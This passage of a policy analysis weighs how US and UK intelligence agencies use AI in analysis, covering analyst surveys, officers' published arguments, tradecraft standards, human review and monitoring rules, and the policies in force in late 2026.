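A further problem is that 239 of the 350 people invited did not reply. About 81 of those who did reply see a large benefit for intelligence analysis. If none of the 239 agreed, the share among everyone invited would be 23 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 91 per cent. Both extremes are implausible, but the true share between them cannot be determined from the survey.

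The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for survey questions on issues where it has its own position. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. In February 2026 it launched a campaign for AI regulation that could cost up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). IST states that its authors alone are responsible for their analysis and that its supporters do not determine the conclusions.

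Several results, including the near tie between speed and safety, do little for FLI's cause. FLI's interests are easier to see in the choice of subject. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) named loss of control and policymakers' appetite for risk as themes in October 2025, three months before work on the questionnaire began. The final report has seven findings on advanced AI timelines and loss of control and four on information warfare and intelligence analysis combined. None of those four measures how often analysts use AI or find it wrong. The title of the press release comes from a single respondent, who wrote that safety would probably keep taking "a back seat" to rapid development.

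### Other surveys

No published survey of intelligence staff from 2025 or 2026 is known to have used a sampling frame, a full list from which to draw people at random. In its invitation to the launch of *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology called the work the "first unclassified survey" of national security practitioners on the subject, which does not rule out classified ones.

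An older survey dealt more directly with intelligence work, but only about five of its 86 respondents were analysts. According to The Cipher Brief, researchers approached 299 current and former national security officials, and 86 answered questions in March 2023 about the intelligence they received. Most of the policymakers relied on open sources for their daily information, and they seemed eager to use tools such as ChatGPT to generate intelligence insights. The answers reflect curiosity more than experience because ChatGPT had been released only months earlier.

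Recent surveys of the US government have mostly asked the people who buy and run technology. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed 200 federal IT decision-makers and influencers about AI and cybersecurity in August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies* describes another survey, of 250 federal IT leaders and influencers, in which nearly 90 per cent said they had adopted AI or intended to. Google Cloud reported that security was the biggest obstacle, at 48 per cent, followed by reliability at 35 per cent. Google sells AI to these agencies, and an IT manager can report that a tool is in use without knowing whether analysts believe its output.

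Studies of related groups cannot replace surveys of intelligence professionals. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion among cadets at the US Military Academy with those of the public, but the cadets have yet to start their careers. Companies also employ intelligence staff, but *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026), a questionnaire for people who analyse risks to businesses, states that nobody has systematic data on how widely these analysts have adopted AI.

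An agency could fill the gap by surveying a random sample of its analysts, since it has a list of its own staff. The British government has about 1,700 analysts, so about 310 replies would be enough to estimate any opinion to within five percentage points, provided nearly everyone selected took part. The agency could publish the percentages without naming any analysts or tools.

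## Arguments intelligence officers have published for and against relying on AI

Some intelligence officers have published their views on AI, mainly in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal, and The Cipher Brief, a security news site that carries commentary by practitioners. Readers can't tell from these essays how many colleagues agree, but the officers explain their reasoning in enough detail for readers to evaluate it. The argument has been going on for several years. Brown (2024), in *The Incalculable Element*, wrote that people in US intelligence were "hotly" debating how quickly and thoroughly to adopt generative AI.

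Most of these writers want a person to make the final judgement. They disagree about how much of the earlier work also counts as judgement, whether reviewers can keep up with faster output, and whether agencies lose more by waiting or by making mistakes.

### Who writes and what they may publish

Intelligence officers' essays on AI rely heavily on principles, invented cases and research on civilians because prepublication review limits the evidence officers can use. The CIA's Prepublication Classification Review Board, which looks for secrets, reviewed *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) by Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer at the research organisation RAND. An officer can write that triage software might discard a crucial message, but probably can't describe a time when it did.

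One CIA officer and one ODNI officer wrote reviews under pen names in CIA's *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 70, No. 1 (Extracts, March 2026)*, which protects them but prevents readers from checking their experience. *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 70, No. 2 (Extracts, June 2026)* added a section on AI, but the public edition contains only unclassified articles, and officers may be arguing more frankly in the classified ones.

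Authors' jobs may also affect what they write. All three people who wrote one of the more ambitious proposals work or used to work in a CIA office for digital futures. A serving analyst who doubts a programme her director has publicly backed has an obvious reason to keep quiet. The published essays may therefore include too few sceptics, and those who do write may soften their criticism.

### The case for rebuilding analysis around software

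In *Software-Defined Intelligence* (September 2026), Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that generative AI has increased the pressure on agencies to radically change how they meet their customers' demands. He warns that the US agencies risk becoming "obsolete" if they don't change. He proposes a craft built around software, which he divides into six forms, along with investments and policy changes to bring it about.

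He had given a similar warning in *An Approach Agile Analysis* (2023). The paper set out a seven-step process for producing finished intelligence, in which all-source analysts and collection experts would work in one team with data engineers and software developers. The process borrows from "agile" software development, in which a team releases an early version, sees how people use it and improves it. On the Tarsia desk, such a team might give the minister's office a rough tracker of naval orders and shipping insurance prices in the first week, then add whatever the minister found missing, instead of sending her one polished paper in October.

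An agency becomes obsolete only if its customers can get analysis elsewhere, and increasingly they can. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* describes decision-makers and soldiers with on-demand access to vast amounts of data and AI-generated insights. The minister could ask a commercial chatbot about the strait while her analysts were still drafting their assessment. The commentary argues that agencies should offer methodological rigour, while others "may optimize for speed, scale, and profit".

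This response works best where an agency has information that commercial chatbots lack, such as reports from an agent in a port authority. A paper drawn mainly from newspapers is much easier to replace. Even if it is more rigorous than a chatbot's answer, a minister may use the chatbot instead if she can't see the difference before her meeting.

Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) propose reorganising intelligence work around teams of human experts and AI systems. These teams would form around urgent or complex problems and revise their analysis as new intelligence arrived. AI would provide computing power, and people would provide reasoning and judgement. *Emergent Intelligence* acknowledges that these ideas rely heavily on substantial advances in AI's ability to combine large and varied datasets.

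In The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a group of practitioners building a new intelligence team propose replacing the intelligence cycle altogether. They describe it as an industrial-era artefact from a time when information was scarce and expert labour was concentrated. They particularly object to making the finished paper the main product, because it leaves out most of the work analysts do in weighing sources and considering rival explanations.

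They would instead have analysts record each of those choices as structured data. The Tarsia file might show that an analyst rated the port agent as fairly reliable on Monday, gave his report on mines half the weight of a satellite photograph, and changed her mind on Thursday. The minister could query this record at any time, and software would present the same analysis differently to a shipping company or an investor. The practitioners compare the work to a trading desk, where traders adjust their positions as news comes in.

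Unlike a finished paper, a continuously updated estimate can change after a manager has approved it. If the estimate for closure is 30 per cent at nine o'clock and 45 per cent at eleven, a manager who approved the first figure has not approved the second. The US standards also require analysts to explain changes in their judgements. A good record would make those explanations easier to write, but someone would still have to decide which changes were important enough to explain.

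### Fluent answers and the illusion of understanding

Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, is more worried in *Judgment Under Tempo* about what fast systems do to their users. He argues that platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make it harder to understand a subject deeply or to withhold a conclusion. This effect is unintended and rarely shows up as an immediate error. He wants analysts to choose their posture explicitly. For example, an analyst might label a note on Tarsia as a quick reading of the morning's messages so that nobody mistakes it for a considered judgement.

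Language models add to this danger because they write well. Readers usually treat a clear structure, the right technical terms and a convincing chain of causes as signs that an author knows the subject. A model can produce all of these even when its answer is wrong. If it explains that Tarsia's navy always trains new crews in the autumn, the analyst may find this sensible, her manager may find it well written, and the minister may assume that one of them has checked it. All three may then wrongly believe that somebody understands the Tarsian navy.

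A manager could test for this illusion by asking the analyst a question the paper doesn't answer, such as what she would expect to see if the crews were experienced. She would probably have an answer if she had worked through the evidence, but might have to ask the model if she had only approved its paragraph.

McMahon cites research on office workers that supports the worry. Some did better with AI, while others did worse because they used it for tasks it was bad at or relied on it too much. Many accepted the tool's output instead of using their own judgement. The studies date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often current models are wrong. But they are still relevant to how people behave, since users have less reason to stay alert when a tool is right more often.

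People can create the same illusion too. Human experts wrote and reviewed the assessments of Iraq's weapons, which were also fluent. A model can also criticize a fluent draft, for example by listing the claims that have no source. This helps if the analyst investigates those claims, but it does little good if she asks the model to fix the problems and accepts its new version.

### Analysis as delegation

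In *AI and Expertise*, also published in September 2026, a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name Martin starts from the idea that decision-makers delegate "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. Like the National Academies, Martin uses "sense-making" to mean analysis itself. A policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations, so the service recruits someone who can. She also can't interpret everything the service collects, so its officers do that for her.

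The minister delegates to the service's linguists because she can't read 40,000 Tarsian messages a week. The linguists can't either, so they rely on triage software. Handing analysis to a machine would be a second delegation, from the service to its software, for the same reason. By this argument, an agency that refused to use AI might fail to do the job the minister had given it.

Someone can usually still answer for delegated work, however. The minister can ask the analyst why she thinks Tarsia is bluffing, challenge her answer and stop relying on her if she is often wrong. If the analyst has only passed on a model's conclusion, the minister has no one who can answer her. The service could avoid this by delegating a task to a model only when one of its staff could still defend the result. It could then delegate counting ships much more readily than judging an admiral's intentions.

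Martin's definition also shows why commercial AI tools threaten the agencies. If analysis is a service that a policymaker delegates because she lacks the capacity to do it herself, she can delegate it to a commercial model. The agency then has to offer her something the model lacks, such as access to secrets or a person who will take responsibility.

### McMahon's test of two US standards

McMahon moves from principles to a list of requirements for an AI tool. He chose two of the nine US tradecraft standards, the third (separating information from judgement) and the fourth (weighing alternative explanations), because a researcher could test them with a simple tool and a sample set of documents.

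He sets seven requirements for the third standard and three for the fourth. One of those three is that any alternative must meet the first seven, so there are nine separate requirements. The table pairs each with a check that a tester could run on a file of reports about Tarsia.

| Requirement | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Cite sources so that an analyst can recreate the finding | Follow every citation to the original report |
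| Mark what comes directly from a document | Compare each quotation with the text |
| Report facts without characterising them | Ask for facts only, then look for words such as "hostile" that no report contains |
| Give the basis for any characterisation | See whether the cited source supports the word "hostile" |
| Keep assumptions consistent, and update them | Add a report that the supposed minelayer was a ferry |
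| Separate information, assumptions and judgement in the requested format | Repeat the same request many times |
| Reach a plausible judgement that fits the evidence | Show it to experts without telling them who wrote it |
| Offer a plausible alternative | Ask the same experts |
| Explain why the alternative is weaker | Remove the evidence against it and see whether its ranking rises |

McMahon published the list in June 2024 as the basis for an experiment and gave no results. He thought AI tools "may well be able to meet these standards". But a tool has to meet all nine requirements in the same answer. If it met each one 95 per cent of the time and its failures were independent, it would meet all nine in only 63 per cent of its answers.

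Newer models have made several of the requirements easier to meet. Citations are now common, and GPT-6.2 Astra almost always followed simple rules in the Google researchers' test of easy questions, so a model like it should seldom mix up three labelled sections. The fifth requirement looks harder to meet, because models in that test sometimes overlooked a changed detail in a familiar puzzle, and the ferry report is that kind of detail.

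Plausibility is a weaker test than it was in 2024 because a model that writes better can make a wrong judgement more plausible, and experts who read only the finished text may approve it. The last check in the table is more demanding because the tester changes the evidence to see whether the model's answer changes. If the model ranks "annual exercise" below "closure" because the usual exercise notice is missing, adding the notice should change the ranking. If the ranking stays the same, the model's stated reason probably didn't determine it.

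McMahon's nine requirements apply mostly to the text a tool produces, but he also wants tools to follow guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on explainable AI. One principle in that guidance is that an explanation must correctly reflect how the system generated its output. The practitioners in *After the Intelligence Cycle* doubt that a language model can meet this principle. They accept that models can produce reasoning, but say that a model's account of its reasoning does not reliably show why it reached a conclusion. A model could therefore meet all nine of McMahon's requirements without meeting this principle.

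### How early judgement begins

McMahon proposes adding a rule to Directive 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" in writing an assessment, and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also calls for a standing group to study how AI affects the standards, and for two committees to imagine an intelligence failure. The first would invent a crisis in which analysts used an AI tool, and the second would work out how the tool might have contributed to a mistake.

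The proposed rule makes clear who is responsible, but an analyst may not know whether she has obeyed it. McMahon himself says it may become harder to separate a tool's suggestions from an analyst's own thinking. The analyst could write down her estimate before reading the model's answer, as participants in the aircraft experiment did before they received advice. Her manager could then see how often she changed her mind and in which direction.

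McMahon deliberately limits the rule to assessments and judgements, leaving out the large volume of data that machine learning may have processed beforehand. This keeps the rule practical, since an analyst can't account for every translation and search result. But *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners, argues that deciding which information to believe, and how strongly, is already analysis. If that is right, McMahon's rule applies too late, because software that puts the message about sea mines among the 39,700 that nobody reads affects the assessment before the analyst forms an opinion.

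The practitioners' own design has a similar gap. Their system sorts and flags the material, and the analyst accepts the result, challenges it or adds context, but only for what the system has shown her. In both proposals, a person is in charge of the conclusion, but software selects most of what that person reads.

The practitioners insist that judgement must stay human because a model's explanations of its conclusions are unreliable, though people's explanations often are too. In the same essay, they complain that analysts have historically formed much of their judgement "reflexively" and recorded it poorly. Asking analysts to fill in a structured record would preserve the reasons they give, which may differ from their actual reasons.

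The better argument for keeping people in charge is that a person can still be questioned and held responsible in a way that a model can't. It applies most strongly to judgements that nobody can score, such as one about an admiral's state of mind, because there is no record of accuracy to rely on. But if a model had forecast 500 ship movements more accurately than the analysts, that record would be a good reason to use its next forecast, even if nobody could explain it.

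### Whether reviewers can keep up

The Cipher Brief article that described analysts waiting hours or days for approval of a machine's quick findings also warns that speeding up one stage can cause problems at the next. Faster collection can overwhelm the people who coordinate it, and faster analysis can produce findings more quickly than they can be sent to readers.

Suppose the Tarsia desk writes three papers a day and its reviewer, who needs two hours for each, can check four. If AI raises the output to ten papers a day, she will fall behind by six a day. She could keep up by spending 48 minutes on each paper, but she would then have less than half the usual time to find mistakes in text that is more fluent than before.

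The article's example of speed in war is an air campaign against Iran in which AI combined targeting data to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Half an hour of human review for each target would take around 170 hours a day, the work of 22 people on eight-hour shifts. An agency could find 22 people, but they would all need the right expertise and access to the same secrets. The article doesn't give the actual review time for each target.

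The article describes a future in which an ambassador can question an AI system, test an assumption and receive a "validated assessment" within half an hour of a meeting. That is plausible if analysts have already validated the main judgements and the system only rearranges them. But if the ambassador asks a question nobody has considered, someone would have to validate the answer in under 30 minutes. The article proposes that leaders redesign, rather than abandon, the standards for sourcing, confidence and review, and decide which parts of the intelligence cycle to speed up together.

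The authors of *After the Intelligence Cycle* have another answer, which is to keep every judgement as the analyst first made it and compare it with what happens. They suggest the Brier score, which for *N* forecasts is

B = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the analyst gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives the strait a 30 per cent chance of closing scores 0.09 if it stays open and 0.49 if it closes. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

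The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950, and Philip Tetlock's forecasting projects, which the practitioners' essay mentions, used it before language models became common. The practitioners therefore go too far when they say that this kind of record makes analytic accuracy measurable for the first time in history, though AI could make the record much easier to keep. They acknowledge that their system would not by itself make analysts more accurate, and that they have not yet shown results over a long period.

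Scoring forecasts also takes many events. Suppose an analyst gives 20 unrelated events a 30 per cent chance each, and nine of them happen. She may be underestimating the danger, but even a perfectly calibrated analyst would see nine or more happen about one time in nine. The essay compares intelligence with weather forecasting, where people once struggled and now expect precise predictions of rain. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, but the Tarsia desk has only one strait to watch, and it may stay open for years.

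Even a good accuracy score comes after a minister has acted on the report, so scoring can't replace review before publication. Scores could help an agency decide where to assign its reviewers. If a tool had a long record of accurate ship counts, a reviewer could check only a sample of them and spend the time saved on a paper about an admiral.

### Companies as suppliers and rivals

Private companies make the models that many agencies use and can also sell analysis directly to the agencies' customers. The practitioners in The Cipher Brief expect to serve finance directors, lawyers and fund managers as well as governments. They argue that a single general report is of little use to such varied readers. Their claim that the cultures of established institutions prevent profound change may be true, but it also favours a new team over its older rivals.

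One of McMahon's requirements, that an analyst be able to recreate her finding, is harder to meet with a company's model. If the supplier changes or withdraws the model, the same request may give a different answer or none. Citations would still let her check the facts, but they wouldn't show why the old model left out a report that the new one included. An agency could keep a fixed copy on its own network, but it would then have to forgo improvements or test every new version before adopting it.

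The agency also has to judge how far to trust the supplier's description of the model. It may not be able to inspect the training data, and the supplier has a commercial interest in keeping the agency as a customer. Another commentary, *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI* in The Cipher Brief, argues that agencies should manage generative AI like a human source. On that view, they should expect suppliers and models to be useful and sometimes wrong, as human sources are.

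### Whether delay or error costs more

Schlickenmaier and McMahon both want the agencies to act now. Schlickenmaier fears that an agency will adapt too slowly and lose its readers, while McMahon thinks that letting a tool's judgement replace an analyst's could have catastrophic consequences. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, favours moving quickly. He told an audience in June 2026 that a risk-free approach to new technology doesn't exist, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*.

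SCSP reported in 2024 that some sceptical managers of analysts had banned generative AI or allowed it only for narrow tasks, such as summarising documents. They doubted that it added much to the work of trained experts, and they had little policy guidance to reassure them. SCSP replied that they were judging the technology by its current abilities, and that future systems would transform analysis. The models have since improved greatly, which vindicates part of that reply but doesn't show that the managers should have let staff rely on the models of 2024.

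The choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let *e* be the share of AI drafts with a serious error, *c* the share of those errors that review catches, *H* the harm from one error and *D* the cost of the delay. Reviewing every draft is worthwhile when

*c* × *e* × *H* > *D*

If 5 per cent of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80 per cent of these errors, review prevents one error in every 25 drafts. Review is then worthwhile if an error does more than 25 times as much harm as delaying a draft to review it. If a better model reduces the error rate to 1 per cent, an error must do more than 125 times as much harm. Reviewers who find fewer errors may also pay less attention. If they then catch only 20 per cent, an error must do more than 500 times as much harm.

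Better models therefore weaken the case for reviewing a routine summary of shipping news, where a mistake does little harm. The case is stronger for a paper that might lead a government to send warships into the strait, because a serious error could start a war. Delaying that paper can also be dangerous, since Tarsia might lay its mines during the review. An agency could shorten the delay by assigning more reviewers instead of skipping the review.

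An agency may underestimate both *e* and the harm from delay. The kind of failure Edmondson describes rarely appears as an immediate error, so the measured value of *e* may be too low. Mulligan warns that fabricators, who invent intelligence and sell it as real, may use AI too, in which case *e* could rise even if the agency's own tools stayed the same. The harm from delay is just as easy to miss. If an analyst without AI never finds the notice cancelling the dockers' leave, nobody records that a banned tool might have found it.

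## How agencies deploy AI and where they keep a human in charge

Agencies have to weigh error against delay before they know how large either will be. Their leaders describe this balance in speeches, and their rules set out how staff must handle it. Together, the speeches and rules show which tasks agencies have given to AI and where they expect a person to step in, but they are not good evidence of what analysts do in practice.

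### The CIA's 300 projects and its first AI report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The count is hard to interpret because a project might be a translation service that thousands of officers use daily or a trial that ended after a month. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarises a Politico article, describes the projects as tests in areas such as data processing and translation.

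The CIA's technology chief said in an interview published by Fortune (2024) that the agency was already using generative AI in live work by May 2024. A year later, the agency's director of AI, Lakshmi Raman, described a central platform for running models and a searchable store of tools and datasets, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work* (2025).

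Accounts differ on how much of the AI-generated report a machine produced. SCSP, which hosted Ellis's speech, calls the report "AI-assisted" in its summary of the speech, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. The Decoder calls it "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) states that no human was involved, but says only that it "may be" the first such report.

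None of these accounts identifies anyone who checked the report before it went out. If a machine wrote the whole text, an officer may still have read every line, or nobody may have read it.

Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, links the report to the Directorate of Operations, which runs the CIA's agents. That directorate mainly issues raw reports of what sources said, and analysts weigh them later. If the post is right, the AI may only have put an officer's notes into a standard format, a much smaller task than judging whether Tarsia will close the strait. Even so, only the officer who met the agent could tell whether the software had changed "they may lay mines" to "they will lay mines".

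Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Key judgements are a paper's main conclusions, and a busy minister may read nothing else. Drafting one means choosing between terms such as "unlikely" and "realistic possibility", and most analysts would consider that choice part of their thinking. An analyst still makes that choice herself if she writes down her own view and then asks the software to tighten it, but she may anchor on the software's draft if she starts from it.

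The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in a speech on 30 June that no risk-free approach exists, and promised that the agency would experiment and "course correct" as it went. He added in the prepared text, CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), that "only people can decide which path to follow".

People can only correct mistakes they notice, though. If a linguist spots a mistranslation, engineers can start fixing it the next day, but nobody can correct for a message that triage software has hidden.

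Ratcliffe also reported nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months. Under the old system, buying a major product could take 24 months, and a security assessment took at least nine more. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. Ratcliffe didn't explain how it tests the accuracy of what it buys.

### Other American and British services

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects US signals intelligence, wants AI to help analysts sift its data. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". The agency is also reorganising around new mission centres, one of them for AI. Collins (2026), drawing on other outlets' anonymous sources, wrote in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* that the change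 was due to begin in October and be fully in place by January 2027. Under the published outline, an AI centre could set common tests for every tool, or its director could come under pressure to spread tools quickly.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US military, has a tool called ChatDIA. SCSP reported that technical experts working alongside military commands can deploy such tools in as little as three months and change the code as commanders' needs shift. This should make the tools more useful, but test results may be out of date within a month.

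In 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, said her staff had used AI to help release tens of thousands of documents on the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, instead of having people go through every page, according to CIO Dive. An agency had also given its staff a chatbot. Once declassification makes a name public, nobody can make it secret again.

Britain's GCHQ has published more about why it needs AI than about which AI systems it uses. Its 2021 paper on AI ethics named possible uses such as tracing trafficking networks and detecting state disinformation. Neither that paper nor the study by Hughes and colleagues shows how many GCHQ analysts use a language model or how often they overrule one.

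The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) was using AI by 2024, according to Semafor. Its former chief, Sir Richard Moore, told the SCSP summit that AI shortens the time between picking up battlefield information and acting on it. That speed is valuable in war, but some of the time saved is time people used to spend checking the information.

### Review at each level of consequence

The uses that agencies have disclosed or planned fall into four groups, according to what a mistake could do.

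| Use | Examples | Effect of a mistake | Main human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and search | CIA translation projects; NSA data sifting | Evidence is distorted or never seen | Tests of the tool; checks against the original |
| Drafting | The CIA's AI-generated report | A reader believes something the sources don't support | Approval before release; labels |
| Judgement | Planned help with key judgements | A minister makes a bad decision | Challenge by colleagues; a named person who answers for the result |
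| Action | Declassification; selection of military targets | A secret gets out or somebody dies | Permission beforehand, or monitoring with power to stop |

Nobody can approve each output in translation and search, so most checking has to happen before staff use the tool. In December 2025 Congress required the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk. The law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, mentions machine translation and object detection and recognition. It also requires agencies to track how well their AI performs after they buy or build it.

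Testing tools in proportion to their risk is difficult, because a tool's risk depends on who uses its output next. A mistranslated verb does little harm in a linguist's queue, but it may end up in a draft, support a key judgement and lead a minister to send escorts. Before rating the translation tool as low-risk, testers would need to know where its output goes.

When agencies use AI for drafting, the usual safeguard is a manager's approval, and labels show later readers where AI was involved. ODNI's Directive 505 requires agencies to inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice to protect operations, sources or security. The directive mostly exempts free public AI tools that staff use on the same terms as everyone else, so an analyst who gets background on Tarsian shipping from a public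 chatbot may not have to label it.

The separate US citation standard of 2024 covers both classification models and generative systems, and calls for agencies to minimise sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*. Citations will probably be more useful than watermarks in the long run. If every analytic platform has a built-in assistant within two years, AI may have influenced nearly every paper, and a label on all of them would give the minister no useful information. She would learn more from a note showing that software translated the intercepts but an analyst wrote the judgements.

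Agencies can also limit who sees AI output. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued at the SCSP summit for letting analysts experiment broadly while keeping unrefined output away from policymakers. Such a pilot lets an agency learn from mistakes before they affect policymakers, provided somebody records them. Its results can mislead, however, because volunteers are often more skilled and more patient than the colleagues who get the tool later.

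ODNI makes staff responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. They must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings when appropriate, which comes closest to a general right to refuse its advice.

### Approval and monitoring

The rules on using AI to take action are changing the most. Insurance Journal (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that in June 2026 the Pentagon made it possible to use AI more widely in selecting battle targets. People now initiate action, but under the Pentagon's revised principles AI could do so while people monitor it.

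The difference is largest when reviewers are busy. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of them mistakes, and the officer in charge has time to examine half of the mistakes and half of the correct actions. She catches 80 per cent of the mistakes she examines.

| Rule | Proposals she never examines | Mistakes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens without her approval | 500 wait | 10 |
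| The system acts unless she stops it | 500 go ahead | 60 |

With the same skill and effort, an overloaded officer causes delays under the first rule and makes mistakes under the second. Delay can kill people too if a missile is on its way, so monitoring may be the better rule for defending a ship. The case for monitoring is much weaker when the officer is choosing a target that will still be there tomorrow.

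The government bans some AI applications and uses. Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to have DeepSeek, a Chinese AI application, removed from the agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for security and research. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance.

Suppliers have also banned some uses. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, refused to lift restrictions on using its tools for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Defense One, the defense secretary then designated its products a supply-chain risk and Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, which the company challenged in court. Ellis said, without naming Anthropic, that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it. His position is supported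 by officials' accountability to voters, which companies lack, but a supplier's refusal was also one of the few checks from outside government on how agencies use AI.

### Rules in force in December 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, is now the main statement of US policy on AI in national security. It orders agencies to give staff the most advanced models "without delay" and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It also rescinds the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and "associated guidance".

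This creates a problem for Directive 505, which ODNI's previous leadership signed on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. The new administration kept it with technical amendments, and it was still on ODNI's list of directives in July 2026. But it requires agencies to carry out impact assessments and follow minimum risk practices set out in NSM-25 and its companion framework, both of which the president has since withdrawn. The directive itself contains the duties to label output and to let staff reject it, so those duties do not depend on NSM-25.

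| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Bearing on human review |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 203 | In force | Sourcing, uncertainty and alternatives, however the draft was made |
| US Directive 505 | Not publicly withdrawn; risk provisions uncertain | Labels, audits, staff accountability and power to reject |
| US statute on AI in intelligence, amended 2025 | In force | Testing in proportion to risk; tracking of performance |
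| US memorandum NSPM-11 | In force | Accountable leaders; faster deployment |
| UK Common Analytical Standards | In force | Auditable reasoning, rigour and objectivity |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act 2016, as amended | In force | Authorisation for intrusive collection and bulk datasets |

Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy, with a classified annex, on governing AI in national security systems. Because the annex is classified, outsiders cannot be sure which risk practices agencies must follow. The testing duties in the statute are the most secure US safeguards specific to AI, because a president's memorandum cannot repeal them.

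British analysts work under general rules that apply whether or not they use AI. They keep records so that their assessments can be audited, and those records should include any AI model they relied on. There is no known published British counterpart to Directive 505. British managers may require as much checking as American managers do, but people outside government have fewer published rules to judge them by.

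The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Monitoring a system after it has acted would satisfy that definition. Insurance Journal noted that the memorandum does not directly settle how much human involvement AI tools require. The memorandum does forbid suppliers from materially modifying a mission system without the government's knowledge and approval, which could help analysts who need to recreate a finding.

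### The goal of readiness by 2025

Some of the current urgency dates from 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, called for an "AI-ready" intelligence community by 2025. Its *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* defined this as staff with basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout the intelligence cycle. The commission wanted agencies to start at once to run all available data through AI before analysts reviewed it, and to send out products at machine speed.

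By the end of 2025 the agencies had many of the parts that the commission's target required. The CIA had its 300 projects, a shared platform and a training centre. Yet the June 2026 memorandum told officials to develop an AI curriculum, plan for enough computing power and close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Ratcliffe was still trying to standardise the CIA's data that summer. The agencies missed the target as the commission defined it, though it is impossible to tell by how much without figures on who has access to what.

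The commission also recommended a senior council to weigh the technical risks of new systems against the operational risks of falling behind. That was sensible because the two risks usually fall on different people, since officials hear complaints when they delay a tool and analysts answer for errors in the papers they sign. But the goal measured readiness by access and skills, so an agency could have met it in full without knowing whether AI had made its assessments more accurate.

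### Whether the caution will last

Competition is the usual reason for shortening the checks. Ellis warned that China aims to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, according to Legal Tech Monitor. A US intelligence officer in the Pacific told the SCSP summit that failing to adopt AI carries more risk than adopting it. Competition also comes from commercial rivals, as Schlickenmaier's fear of obsolescence shows.

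Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) judged that the June presidential memorandum on AI kept the language of human accountability but dropped requirements for several layers of review before deployment. The article also found no dedicated mechanism for enforcing the memorandum's civil liberties protections. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC, a US privacy group, dismissed the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service.

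Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the same memorandum, along with an executive order on AI security, as a turn towards caution. Klare was comparing the administration with its first year, when it gave AI companies relative freedom, whereas the critics were comparing it with the Biden rules. A government can also watch AI companies more closely while requiring less of its own analysts before they use a model.

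Better evidence suggests that some caution has become established. The duty to let staff reject AI findings remained in place after a change of president. Congress added testing requirements in December 2025, when enthusiasm for AI was already high. Ellis and Ratcliffe both promised to keep people in charge of judgement, even in speeches meant to advertise speed. Those promises were easy to give, but having made them, either man would find it hard to announce later that a machine had made the decision.

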